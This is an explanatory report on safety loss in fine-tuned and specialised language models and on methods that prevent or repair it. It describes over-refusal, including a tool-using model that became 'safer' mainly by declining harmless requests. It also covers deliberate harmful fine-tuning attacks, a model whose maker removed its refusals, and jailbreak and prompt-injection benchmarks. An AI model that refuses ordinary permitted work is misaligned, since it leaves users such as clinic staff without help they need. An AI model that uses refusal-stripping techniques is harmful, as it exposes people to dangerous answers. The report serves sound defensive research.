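# Why users of third-party and specialised AI models often cannot apply training-time safety methods

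## What is a training-time safety intervention, and who cannot make one?

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, summarise records or write code. Most organisations that use such a model did not train it. A hospital group or a law firm typically builds a product on somebody else's model, often a version that a third party has trained further for its field. Retraining is the obvious remedy if the model gives dangerous answers, but several groups of researchers argue that many users cannot do this, and give this as a reason to work on methods that do not involve training. Whether the argument holds depends on what retraining requires and which of those things each kind of user has.

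The *supplier* is whoever trained or fine-tuned a model that another party uses, and the *deployer* is the practitioner who puts that model into use. The distinction blurs easily. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) counts anyone who modifies another actor's model as a "downstream developer", even if they only build software around it.

### How a model reaches its user

A model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units affect one another. Training adjusts these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training in stages. In *pretraining*, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a *base model*, which can continue almost any text, including harmful text.

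Safety alignment comes next, as part of what developers call post-training. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), this usually involves training on examples of instructions and good answers, and on preferences between answers. The resulting model follows instructions but declines those that break its developer's policies, such as a request for help with violence. Researchers usually judge the model by its *refusal rate*, the share of harmful requests it declines, and by its *over-refusal*, how often it declines harmless ones. Both measures are needed because a model that declined every request would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless.

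*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A supplier that fine-tunes a model on clinical notes or case law produces a *specialised model*. If the supplier started from a safety-trained general model, that model is the *aligned ancestor*. Some suppliers start instead from a base model, which has no safety training to lose.

Many suppliers fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. Instead, they train a *LoRA adapter* (short for low-rank adaptation), which is a small set of added weights. For a table of weights W with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses W + (α/r)BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, α is a scaling factor and r is a small number. Training then has to find r(d + k) values instead of dk. With d and k both at 4,096 and r at 16, that is about 131,000 values instead of 16.8 million. *You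 Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) reports that public repositories hold hundreds of thousands of adapters, and that practitioners who want a medical or legal expert model download an adapter and merge it into a base model trained by a third party.

Finally, the supplier releases the model. It can publish the weights for download, which makes the model *open-weight*, or keep them on its own machines and let customers send requests through an API (application programming interface), usually for a fee. It can also sell a product built around the model, such as ChatGPT, in which OpenAI combines models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Filters that block harmful requests are often part of the product rather than the model, so someone who downloads only the weights does not get them. One company may align a model, another may specialise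 it and a third may offer it to patients, without any contact between them.

### Training, patching and steering

*Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes alignment at training time from alignment at inference time, when a finished model is run to get an answer. In the paper's notation, training-time alignment replaces the weights θ of a model M with new values θ′, so that the answer to a user's request x becomes y = M(x; θ′). Inference-time alignment leaves θ unchanged and places a mechanism D around the model, so that the user receives y′ = D(x, M).

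A *training-time intervention* is a safety measure that changes a model's weights through training, whether before, during or after the model is fine-tuned for a particular field. In a simple example, a supplier preparing a medical model writes several thousand dangerous requests, pairs each with a refusal, mixes them into its clinical data, and trains the model on the combined set.

Xu and colleagues' notation has no separate place for the *weight patch*, which also gives the model new weights but computes the change directly, without further training. Han and Takahashi (2026) give an example in *Safety Direction Adapter*. They run harmful and harmless prompts through an aligned ancestor and record its *hidden states*, the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer. In the simplest version, they average the hidden states for each set of prompts and subtract one average from the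 other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that separates requests it should refuse from requests it should answer. They write this direction into a small weight update, which a deployer can attach to a specialised model of the same family and remove if it does harm.

An *inference-time method* acts while the model answers and leaves its weights unchanged. The most familiar type uses a *guard model*, a separate classifier that checks prompts or answers for harmful content. In the lighter of Xu and colleagues' two designs, a guard model reads each request before the main model does. It then either triggers a fixed refusal or writes a short risk report, which the system places before the request. More complex methods use a *guidance model*, a well-aligned second model that steers the specialised one through its hidden states or its *token probabilities*, the scores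 it gives each possible next word piece.

### The claim and where it comes from

*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) presents CREST, an inference-time method that steers hidden states. Appendix A.1, which contains the fullest version of the claim, reviews the training-time alternatives and states that they share four requirements.

1. *Control of training*, or in their words "control over the training process". One method in their review, Vaccine, hardens a model during alignment, before anybody fine-tunes it. A firm that receives the model afterwards has missed the moment.
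2. *Access to weights*. A user who cannot reach the numbers cannot change them.
3. *Cost of retraining*, which the appendix describes as "substantial computational resources".
4. *Hyperparameter tuning*. A hyperparameter is a setting that people choose and the model does not learn, such as the learning rate, which fixes how far each training step moves the weights. Gan and colleagues say that somebody has to tune such settings with care "to balance safety and task performance". Push too gently and the refusal rate stays low; push too hard and a medical model declines to tell a nurse the maximum dose of a common painkiller.

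The paper concludes that for "many practitioners", especially those who use specialised models from third parties or who have little computing power, "such training-time interventions are unavailable". It cites no survey for this and doesn't count the practitioners affected. The introduction has a shorter version of the claim, which mentions only computing resources and also lacks evidence. The experiments test whether CREST works, so they don't show who was unable to retrain a model. The claim may still be true, but the paper states it only in passing, as a plausible premise.

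Of the four requirements, control and access depend on permission, which a practitioner either has or lacks, while cost and tuning are matters of degree that a firm can address by spending more. Some methods in the review probably don't have all four requirements. For example, the review by Gan and colleagues includes Antidote, which prunes harmful weights after fine-tuning has finished, so someone who holds the weights could use it with no say in the original training run. Calling these methods unavailable to a given practitioner is therefore a much stronger claim than saying that retraining is hard, because it means that every method on offer runs into some constraint the practitioner cannot lift.

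The workshop abstract of *ALIGNBEAM*, an inference-time method that mixes the token probabilities of two models, similarly states that "retraining presupposes weights, data, and compute". Weights and compute are among the four constraints. The abstract omits the other two, tuning and control of training, and adds data.

Training-time interventions also need data that practitioners may not have. Arazzi and colleagues point out that a practitioner who downloads a finished adapter has neither the domain data used to train it nor a set of safety examples. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* that preference training is expensive and needs domain-specific examples that practitioners often lack. Both groups are making the case for their own weight patches, so they have an interest in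 presenting training as difficult. A firm can pay to write or buy safety examples, but it cannot buy the original domain data where privacy rules or licences keep that data closed, as they can with patient records.

The full *ALIGNBEAM* paper (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) drops that clause from its abstract and raises another objection in its introduction, that as few as 100 steps of harmless fine-tuning can undo safety retraining. This objection concerns how long the effects of retraining last, not who can do it. It should worry a supplier whose customers will keep fine-tuning the model more than a deployer who retrains once, as the last step, and then leaves the model alone.

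### Four users

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which followed an April 2024 workshop with GitHub, sorts the field into model providers, model adapters, hosting services and application developers. These categories describe what a company does, but its ability to retrain a model depends more on what it holds. That ability differs considerably across four cases.

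An **API user** sends requests to a closed model and gets answers back, as an insurer might for a customer chatbot. The insurer has neither the control nor the access needed to train the model, whatever its budget, so questions of cost and tuning don't arise. Xu and colleagues design for users in this position.

A **service fine-tuner** uploads examples to a supplier, which trains a customised version of a model and serves it through an API. Partnership on AI notes that downstream developers can fine-tune some closed models. This user chooses the data and perhaps a few settings but never holds the weights, so they have only partial control. They pay the supplier for the training, and they can use a method that changes the training procedure itself only if the supplier offers it.

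A **downloader** takes a finished specialised model from a public repository and so has access to its weights. No one can change the training run that produced the model, but nothing technical prevents the downloader from starting a new run from those weights. Whether that is feasible depends on cost, tuning and data.

A **product buyer** licenses software that contains a model, and may not know which model it is. All four constraints apply to the buyer, and only the vendor can loosen any of them. The buyer can ask questions, write conditions into the contract, or choose another vendor.

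The appendix's phrase about specialised models from third parties could cover all four. It fits the API user and the product buyer well, but one of the four constraints does not apply to the downloader. Most papers on weight patches and on steering hidden states are written with the downloader in mind.

### A clinic-software firm

As a hypothetical example, a small firm that makes software for clinics wants a tool to draft replies to patients' messages and answer staff questions about medicines. It downloads a medical model with 8 billion parameters (here, the same as weights) from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. Stored at two bytes each, the parameters fill about 16 gigabytes, so the model can run on a single good graphics card. MedLlama-3-8B, which Chawla and colleagues tested, is a real model of this kind. The firm is both a downloader and a deployer, and the clinics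 that license its software are product buyers.

The model comes with a *model card*, a page where the supplier documents the model. The card lists the medical field and the fine-tuning method, but not the training data, the hyperparameters or any safety measures.

Such cards are common. Han and Takahashi collected 2,322 cards for models derived from Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and used a language model to assess what each one documented. It found the training dataset documented in 815 cards (35 per cent) and anything about safety in 324 (14 per cent). Of the 2,319 cards it scored on all four questions (task, method, dataset and safety), 213 passed on all four. Han and Takahashi had already filtered the cards for words related to fine-tuning and safety, so the sample is not random and, if anything, should overstate how much suppliers document.

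Other counts give similar figures. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) covers about 98,000 models and reports training datasets for 39 per cent, hyperparameters for 25 per cent and a safety risk assessment for just under 10 per cent. It also reports a statement of intended use for none of them, which is hard to believe and suggests that the extraction misses some of what the cards contain. But *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) used manual inspection and found that nearly 68 per cent of models had no information about training data and about 85 per cent left out the training process. Three methods of counting thus put the share of models with documented training data somewhere between 32 and 39 per cent. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) adds that the information suppliers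 do disclose is more useful for development than for reuse or evaluation by others.

The clinic-software firm holds the weights, so it could in principle retrain the model. But it does not know which clinical data it would need to mix back in to protect the model's medical skill, or which learning rate the supplier used, and nobody on its staff has tuned a model before. The card also lists no aligned ancestor, so the firm cannot tell from the documentation whether its model lost its safety training or never had any.

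## Do specialised models lose the safety training of the models they were built from?

The clinic-software firm's uncertainty about its medical model goes back to a finding from 2023. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, which appeared at a conference in 2024, that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. A supplier could train a well-behaved general model on ordinary questions and answers and unintentionally make it more willing to help with a poisoning. Papers on repairing specialised models usually start from this finding, but it comes from experiments. The evidence on whether specialised models on public repositories have actually lost their safety training is thinner and more mixed than the repair papers tend to suggest.

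### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

A model writes its answer one token (a word piece) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. An answer that opens with "I cannot help" will almost certainly continue as a refusal, while one that opens with "Sure, here are the steps" will probably continue as instructions. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety training mostly changes these first few tokens, making a refusal the likely opening. The data used to specialise a model usually consist of questions followed directly by answers, so training on them makes a direct answer the more likely opening, and this can carry over to dangerous requests.

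Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found some support for this account while testing ALIGNBEAM. They took the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has no safety training, and let a small aligned model influence only the first three tokens of each answer. Refusals on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, rose from 17.5 to 92.7 per cent. Extending the influence to 20 tokens raised refusals to 97.3 per cent. In a similar test, though, an unaligned small model of the same size raised refusals to 69.4 per cent, partly because the method also picks the safest of several candidate answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the opening of an answer shapes the rest than it is evidence of which part of an answer safety training changes.

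In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the weak point inside the network. They fine-tuned aligned models on just 100 harmless examples. Before fine-tuning, the models gave unsafe answers to almost none of the harmful requests in the test. Afterwards they gave unsafe answers to up to 85.7 per cent, while their accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10 per cent.

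One earlier explanation was that a few unusual examples in the harmless data pull the weights against the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this with the examples that conflicted most with safety, those that conflicted least, and a random selection. All three sets weakened refusals to a comparable degree. If that holds generally, a supplier cannot protect a model just by screening out unusual examples.

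Their own explanation rests on how sensitive the model's answers are to small changes in its weights. For a block of weights b they compute

F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ,

where N is the number of examples and gᵢ is the gradient, with respect to those weights, of the log probability that the model gives to the desired answer to request i. For a harmful request the desired answer is a refusal, and for a science question it is the correct answer. The largest eigenvalue of F, which the paper calls *sharpness*, measures how strongly that probability responds to a change in the most sensitive direction.

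Sensitivity for refusals was concentrated, with the strongest direction accounting for 49 per cent of it, compared with 27 per cent for science questions. Safety training had lowered the sharpness about a hundredfold across most layers. After training on the 100 harmless examples, sharpness rose again in the last layer, by a factor of 11.2 for refusals and only 1.2 for science questions. Small changes to the weights can then disrupt refusals while leaving most knowledge in place.

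Guo and colleagues also decoded the hidden states at each layer as if that layer were the last, and compared the scores of words that begin refusals and words that begin compliant answers. After fine-tuning, the refusal scores still rose from layer to layer, but the compliance scores rose earlier and went higher. The model still computes something that marks the request as harmful, but its last layers no longer turn this into a refusal. This would explain why a few safety examples can bring refusals back, and why a fixed refusal-style opening can halve the rate of unsafe answers without changing the weights. It also fits the early-token account, since the failure appears as the answer begins.

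LoRA adapters reduced the early collapse, but the protection weakened as the amount of training data grew. This matters for specialised models because suppliers usually train on far more than 100 examples. However, Guo and colleagues aligned at least some of their test models themselves, and a large developer's safety training may be more durable. Such laboratory results give a reason to suspect that a downloaded model has lost safety training, but they can't establish whether it has.

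### An audit of public models

Han and Takahashi tested models that other people had already released. Alongside the survey of model cards for Llama-3.1-8B, they carried out a census of smaller models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They ranked text-generation models with 1 to 2 billion parameters released since September 2024 by number of derivatives. Llama-3.2-1B had the most, with 845 fine-tuned versions and 617 adapters. The four leading families had 2,688 derivatives in total, and 1,298 of these had cards that mentioned fine-tuning or safety.

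Han and Takahashi then hand-picked a small, varied set of models from those with better-documented cards. Some cards had safety notes and some had none, and they deliberately included models whose makers had tried to remove refusals. For testing, they kept eight models from the Llama family and four from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family, both of which had an aligned version available for comparison. They added four derivatives each of the larger Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B. A hand-picked sample of twenty cannot show what share of public models are damaged, and they state that their averages describe only this selection.

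The audit scored each model on four axes, using 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total:

- *Safety* covers five sets of harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in the text that a model reads).
- *Cyber* covers five sets of requests for help with hacking or dangerous code.
- *Excess* measures over-refusal on three sets of harmless requests that may look suspicious.
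- *General* covers knowledge and reasoning, with two sets of questions.

For the first two axes, a benchmark's score is the percentage of answers that are safe. For over-refusal it is the percentage of harmless requests that the model does not decline, and for general ability it is the percentage of correct answers. Each axis score is the simple average of its benchmark scores, and higher is always better. About 60 per cent of the prompts were used to build the patch that the same paper proposes, and the scores come only from the other 40 per cent. Every model received the same system prompt, which told it to refuse unsafe requests, so a deployer who uses a different prompt may get different results.

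The table shows how many points each smaller model lost compared with the aligned version of its family. A negative number is a gain.

| Model | Purpose | Safety | Cyber | Excess | General |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Llama-3.2-1B family** | | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Base model, before instruction training | 17.5 | 34.5 | −3.5 | 13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, with content-safety data | 14.2 | 29.9 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
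| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | 5.7 | −4.3 | 1.7 | 12.0 |
| code-instruct | Code | 3.1 | 2.1 | −12.6 | 12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | 2.0 | −16.2 | −10.3 | 9.9 |
| Abliterated | Removal of refusals | 1.9 | −0.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| APIGen-FC | Generating API calls | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Step-by-step instructions | −6.2 | −11.6 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| *Mean of eight* | | 4.9 | 4.8 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
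| **Qwen3-1.7B family** | | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | 13.5 | 15.8 | 9.0 | 16.9 |
| hh_harmful | Instruction following, with harmful data | 2.7 | −2.9 | 18.6 | 5.9 |
| DynaGuard | Guard model | −0.5 | 4.3 | 23.0 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using tools | −18.5 | −8.2 | 29.7 | 0.6 |
| *Mean of four* | | −0.7 | 2.3 | 20.1 | 9.2 |

The Llama models lost an average of 4.9 points on safety and 9.5 on general ability. The second figure is less informative than it seems, because the aligned Llama-3.2-1B scored only 16.9 out of 100 on general ability, which left little to lose and little room to measure a loss. The paper treats general ability as a weak guide for the smallest models. The larger models started with higher scores and still lost 13.4 points in the 8-billion-parameter family and 8.5 in the 27-billion-parameter family.

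Safety results for individual models vary far more than the averages suggest. The Llama models ranged from a loss of 17.5 points to a gain of 6.2 for Vikhr-Instruct, whose model card has no safety note. The Qwen models had no average loss on safety, but only because the tool-using model's gain of 18.5 points offset Sushi-Coder's loss of 13.5. The tool-using model also lost almost 30 points on over-refusal, so it appears to have become safer mainly by refusing more requests overall. That would not help a clinic whose staff often ask about doses.

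The larger families are no more consistent. On average, the derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.4 points on safety but lost 8.4 on cyber, while those of Qwen3.5-27B lost 2.3 on safety and stayed level on cyber. Each group has only four models, so a single unusual one can determine the average, and some of them are unusual. DynaGuard, for instance, is a guard model, so its tendency to decline harmless requests is weak evidence of damage to a chatbot.

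The scoring is another reason for caution. Three language models judged each answer, and the majority label counted. Han and Takahashi report that all three judges agreed on only 22.4 per cent of about 276,000 answers collected after the patch was applied. With two labels to choose from, random labelling would produce agreement 25 per cent of the time. The labels were much more reliable on some benchmarks. A fourth model from outside the panel checked samples and matched the majority on 95 per cent of multiple-choice answers and 79 per cent of answers to HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. On a cyber benchmark it matched only 52.5 per cent.

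The cyber column therefore deserves little weight, and a safety difference of two or three points could easily be noise. The result for Abliterated is another reason to doubt small differences. Its maker edited the weights specifically to remove refusals, yet its safety score fell by only 1.9 points, so either the edit did very little or the scoring missed its effect. Losses of 13 points or more are harder to attribute to noise.

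### Safety that was lost and safety that was never there

The largest safety loss in the table is for Llama-3.2-1B, which never had the safety training that the audit measures it against. It is the base model from which Meta made its aligned version. Han and Takahashi included it to see whether their patch would help such a model, but it also counts towards the average loss from fine-tuning. Excluding it lowers the mean safety loss from 4.9 points across all eight models to about 3.1 across the other seven.

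The same problem may affect two more models. The audit measured how far one table of weights in a middle layer of each model had moved from the same table in the aligned model. This drift is 100 × ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, where W is the aligned model's table, ΔW is the difference between the two tables, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct had exactly the same drift as the base model, 18.3 per cent, while the other five had drifted between 0.9 and 3.8 per cent. Fine-tuning tends to change weights only a little, so the makers of these two models most likely started from the base model rather than the aligned one.

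If so, Aegis-SFT-DPO started 17.5 points behind the aligned model in safety and recovered about 3.3 of them through its training, which used safety data, so it did not lose the 14.2 points that separate the two models. The remaining five Llama models lost an average of 0.9 points, which is too small to distinguish from noise. This is an inference from one measurement, and the suppliers' documentation could overturn it. Still, it shows how much of an apparent loss can come from comparing a model with the wrong ancestor.

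The same confusion runs through the evidence on medical and financial models. Chawla and colleagues describe three specialised models as ones whose safety fine-tuning has eroded: MedLlama-3-8B for medicine, Finance-Llama3-8B for finance, and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct for mathematics. But the same paper lists the first two as base models, and an appendix describes the third as never trained to refuse. For comparison it also tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. These are the refusal rates in per cent, before any repair:

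| Model | HarmBench-Standard | HarmBench-Contextual | AdvBench | Sorry-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B (no safety training) | 15.0 | 8.1 | 17.5 | 10.9 |
| MedLlama-3-8B | 16.8 | 9.7 | 40.2 | 18.0 |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 23.4 | 30.6 | 29.6 | 55.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 12.6 | 9.7 | 11.2 | 13.2 |

The medical model refused about as often as the unaligned Llama on both HarmBench sets and considerably more often on AdvBench. The finance model refused more often on all four. If fine-tuning had worn away a layer of safety training, what remained was no worse than having had none. (The medical figures need some care, because another table in the appendix states that the evaluation logs did not record this model's baseline refusals separately.)

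The suppliers' documentation supports this. The card for John Snow Labs' *JSL-MedLlama-3-8B-v2.0*, the medical model that Chawla and colleagues tested, lists Meta-Llama-3-8B as its base model. Meta released that version without instruction training and published a separate "Instruct" version with safety training. The card for the previous release, *JSL MedLlama 3 8B v1.0*, lists the same base model.

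A public model with the same name as the finance model comes from *Instruction Pre-Training*, which continued the pretraining of Llama3-8B on financial text mixed with questions and answers. If Chawla and colleagues used this model, their finance model too probably began without safety training. At least one of the three "eroded" models, and perhaps all of them, started without alignment.

Domain training can still make such a model more dangerous. Besides counting refusals, Chawla and colleagues used a separate classifier to judge whether each answer was harmful. On HarmBench-Standard, it judged 49.1 per cent of the unaligned Llama's answers harmless, against 35.3 per cent of the medical model's. On HarmBench-Contextual, where each request comes with some background text, the figures were 53.2 and 25.8 per cent. Much of the unaligned model's apparent safety came from answers that were repetitive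 or made no sense. Medical training plausibly taught the other model to answer questions properly, including the harmful ones. On AdvBench, however, the medical model did better, with 59.2 per cent of its answers judged harmless against 52.5 per cent of the unaligned model's.

A dangerous answer is equally harmful to a patient whether the model lost its safety training or never had any, but the two cases call for different remedies from the deployer. If Guo and colleagues are right, a model that has lost its refusals still computes much of what it needs to refuse, so a light repair may be enough. A model built from a base model may have no such mechanism to restore, in which case the deployer would have to transfer safety behaviour from another model or add it from scratch.

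### Measuring before repairing

Some specialised models need no repair to their refusals. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, scored 0.99 for patient safety before any repair. A deployer who repaired it anyway could barely improve that score and might make the model refuse harmless questions more often. One high score doesn't show that a model is safe for every use, but it does show that specialisation doesn't always leave a model unsafe.

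Model cards seldom show whether a specialised model has kept the safety training of the model it was built from. Of the 1,298 cards for small models in Han and Takahashi's census, 362 (28 per cent) documented the training data and 147 (11 per cent) mentioned safety at all. Only 65 of the 1,286 cards that they scored on all four questions documented the task, method, data and safety together. Cards for derivatives of the much larger Qwen3.5-27B documented the data more often (57 of 114), but only 12 mentioned safety. When the cards for Llama-3.1-8B are included, 483 of 3,734 cards (13 per cent) mentioned safety.

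Even that figure overstates how many suppliers protected their models, because the census counted any stated intent concerning safety. It counted Abliterated, for example, because the model's maker stated on its card that they had removed the refusals. Of the seven Llama models other than the base model, the four with a safety note lost 4.8 points on average and the three without one lost 0.8. Seven models are far too few to show that a safety note is a bad sign, but these results do not support treating one as reassurance.

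Comparing the internal direction behind refusals in a specialised model and its ancestor is a poor substitute for safety testing. Han and Takahashi measured the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 when they point the same way. Sushi-Coder scored 0.97 but had still lost 13.5 points on safety. Across the 12 smaller models, the rank correlation between the cosine and the overall loss was about −0.23, which is too weak for deciding whether to release a model.

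The remaining option is to test the model itself. The clinic-software firm should give it harmful requests, including some worded as a doctor or nurse might word them, and harmless questions that staff ask every day. Someone should also read a sample of the answers, because the result can depend on how they are scored. When Chawla and colleagues gave MedLlama-3-8B 900 harmful medical requests, a search for standard refusal phrases found refusals in only 15.3 per cent of the answers, while a guard model classified 77.3 per cent of them as safe. Part of the gap arose because the phrase search missed refusals written in clinical language.

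To find out whether the medical model lost its safety training or never had any, the firm also needs to test the parent model it was built from. The quickest way to identify the parent is to check the "base model" entry on the model card. If the entry is missing, the firm can compare the medical model's weights with those of the base and aligned versions of the likely parent, since the supplier probably started from the closer of the two. The firm can then ask the parent the same questions. If the parent refuses questions that the medical model answers, the supplier's training caused the loss. If the parent answers them too, the medical model was never trained to refuse.

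## Which safety methods require control of the training run?

The clinic-software firm can test whether its supplier's training removed the medical model's refusals, but only after the loss has happened. Researchers have proposed many ways to prevent or repair this loss. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts them by whether they are applied during safety alignment, during fine-tuning or afterwards. Repairs made afterwards work on a finished model, but the earlier methods can be applied only by whoever controls the training, which for a downloaded model is the supplier.

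Most tests of these methods measure the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests to which a model gives a harmful answer, so a lower rate is better.

### Before fine-tuning

Developers can apply safety methods as early as pretraining. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Maini and colleagues built SafeLM-1.7B, a small open-weight model, by rewriting web documents from the pretraining data of an ordinary model, SmolLM2-1.7B. They scored each document for risk, rephrased the moderately unsafe ones as safer text with more context, and turned the most unsafe ones into educational articles and dialogues in which harmful requests are refused.

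Shang and colleagues tested how well this *safety pretraining* lasts, using versions of SafeLM and SmolLM2 that had received the same safety post-training. They fine-tuned each model for one pass through GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The success rate of attacks on SafeLM rose from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent, while the rate for SmolLM2 rose from 2.6 to 14.2 per cent. However, SafeLM averaged only 27.4 per cent on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, against 48.0 per cent for SmolLM2. Only the developer who pretrains a model can protect it this way, though anyone who later fine-tunes that model inherits the protection.

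Vaccine and Booster act during safety alignment. Vaccine adds small disturbances to the model's hidden states while it learns to refuse, so that it learns to keep refusing when those states shift. Later fine-tuning also shifts them, and Vaccine is meant to reduce the harm this does. Booster simulates harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to be less affected by it. A supplier that starts from Meta's aligned version of Llama cannot apply either method to the alignment Meta has already done. To use them, it would have to start from the base model and do the alignment itself.

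Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, tested Vaccine by fine-tuning five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples for 20 epochs. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the attack success rate to 96 or 97 per cent, and with Vaccine it still reached 86 to 89 per cent. But Goel and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and 20 epochs of training on only harmful examples is a deliberate attack. The result is weak evidence of how Vaccine would hold up under ordinary clinical data.

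### During fine-tuning

A supplier that fine-tunes an aligned model can change what the training rewards. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), a method for stopping a model from forgetting an earlier task when it learns a new one, adds a penalty for changing the weights that matter most to the earlier task. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat safety as the earlier task and minimise

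L(θ) = L_user(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

The terms are as follows:

- L_user(θ) is the ordinary training loss, which measures how badly a model with weights θ predicts the answers in the new data.
- θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value in the aligned model before fine-tuning. Squaring the difference makes large changes much more costly than small ones.
- Fᵢ measures how much weight i matters for safety.
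- λ is a hyperparameter that sets how much the penalty counts against the new task.
- Σᵢ adds up the penalties for all the weights.

*Act on What You See* (2026), a robotics paper that uses the same penalty, calculates Fᵢ by averaging (∂L/∂θᵢ)² over examples of safe behaviour, where ∂L/∂θᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes as weight i changes. These averages are the diagonal entries of the matrix F that Guo and colleagues used to measure sharpness. If λ is 1 and two weights with Fᵢ values of 50 and 0.5 both move by 0.01, the penalties are 0.0025 and 0.000025, so training can move the second weight much more freely.

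Alssum and colleagues tested EWC on a version of Llama-2-7B that they had aligned themselves. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless maths problems raised the attack success rate to 66.0 per cent, and EWC reduced it only to 44.8 per cent. After fine-tuning on programming data, the rate was 8.7 per cent with EWC and 46.4 per cent without it, but the share of programming problems that the model solved fell from 20.7 to 8.5 per cent. One possible reason for these mixed results is that EWC scores each weight separately, whereas Guo and colleagues found that sensitivity for refusals lies mostly along one direction, which can combine many weights.

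Showing the model safety examples during fine-tuning worked much better. In the most successful version, called Dark Experience Replay, the supplier stores harmful requests together with the scores that the aligned model gave to each possible next token, then trains the specialised model to reproduce those scores. This held the attack success rate at 0.5 per cent after fine-tuning on either maths or programming, with little loss of skill. It used only 5 per cent as many safety examples as task examples, or 250 for the maths data. In a harder test, where a tenth of the maths data was harmful, cutting the safety examples to 50 raised the attack success rate only from 2.3 to 3.5 per cent. However, after the harder test the model declined 14.4 per cent of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 1.3 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning.

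Mixing refusals into the training data is easier, but the protection weakens with longer training, so a supplier can't assume that a recipe that works for a short run will work for a long one. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned the aligned Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries. Without protection, its attack success rate rose from 1.5 per cent to 28.5 per cent after five epochs and 45.0 per cent after twenty. With safety examples mixed in, the rate was 20.0 per cent after five epochs and 38.5 per cent after twenty. Alssum and colleagues, who trained for only three epochs, found mixing far more effective, with an attack success rate of 7.2 per cent even when a tenth of their programming data was harmful.

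Zhang and colleagues also tested BackdoorAlign, which adds a secret trigger to the safety examples. Whoever runs the model must later add the same trigger to users' prompts to activate the protection. Someone who downloads the model without knowing the trigger could therefore get no benefit from the protection.

A supplier can also leave out risky training data. LARF (layer-aware representation filtering) looks for such data in the model's hidden states. GradShield, from Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, estimates what each example would do to the model's refusals. For a training example x, its score is

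h(x) = g(∇L(x)) · ∇S.

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the training loss on x, and g is the function the optimiser uses to turn a gradient into a training step. The simple safety score S is the model's score for "I" (as in "I cannot") minus its score for "Sure" as the first word of its answer to a harmful request, and ∇S is the gradient of S. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to g(∇L(x)), so a high positive h(x) means learning from x would make a refusal less likely.

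A company using GradShield first fine-tunes on all the data and tests the result. If the model fails the safety test, the company scores every example, removes the highest-scoring ones, and fine-tunes again from the original model. Hu and colleagues tried this with 1,000 harmless examples and 100 harmful ones, and the attack success rate fell from 98 to 1 per cent. Filtering with a guard model instead reduced it to 7 per cent. With 100 examples that were not openly harmful but still weakened refusals, GradShield cut the rate from 75 to 1 per cent, while the guard model left it at 53 per cent.

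All of these experiments had a distinct group of bad examples to remove. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that every kind of harmless example they tried weakened refusals by a similar amount. If a supplier's clinical data have the same effect, removing the worst few examples will not help much. Under GradShield's procedure, the company would then reject the fine-tuning job, which protects the public but leaves the clinic without a model.

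The method that Goel and colleagues propose is *adaptive regularisation*, which adjusts the strength of protection during training. At each step the loss is

(1 − β) × (task loss) + β × (distance from a safe reference model).

The distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the two models' token probabilities differ. The value of β depends on a risk score s between 0 and 1:

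β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) s.

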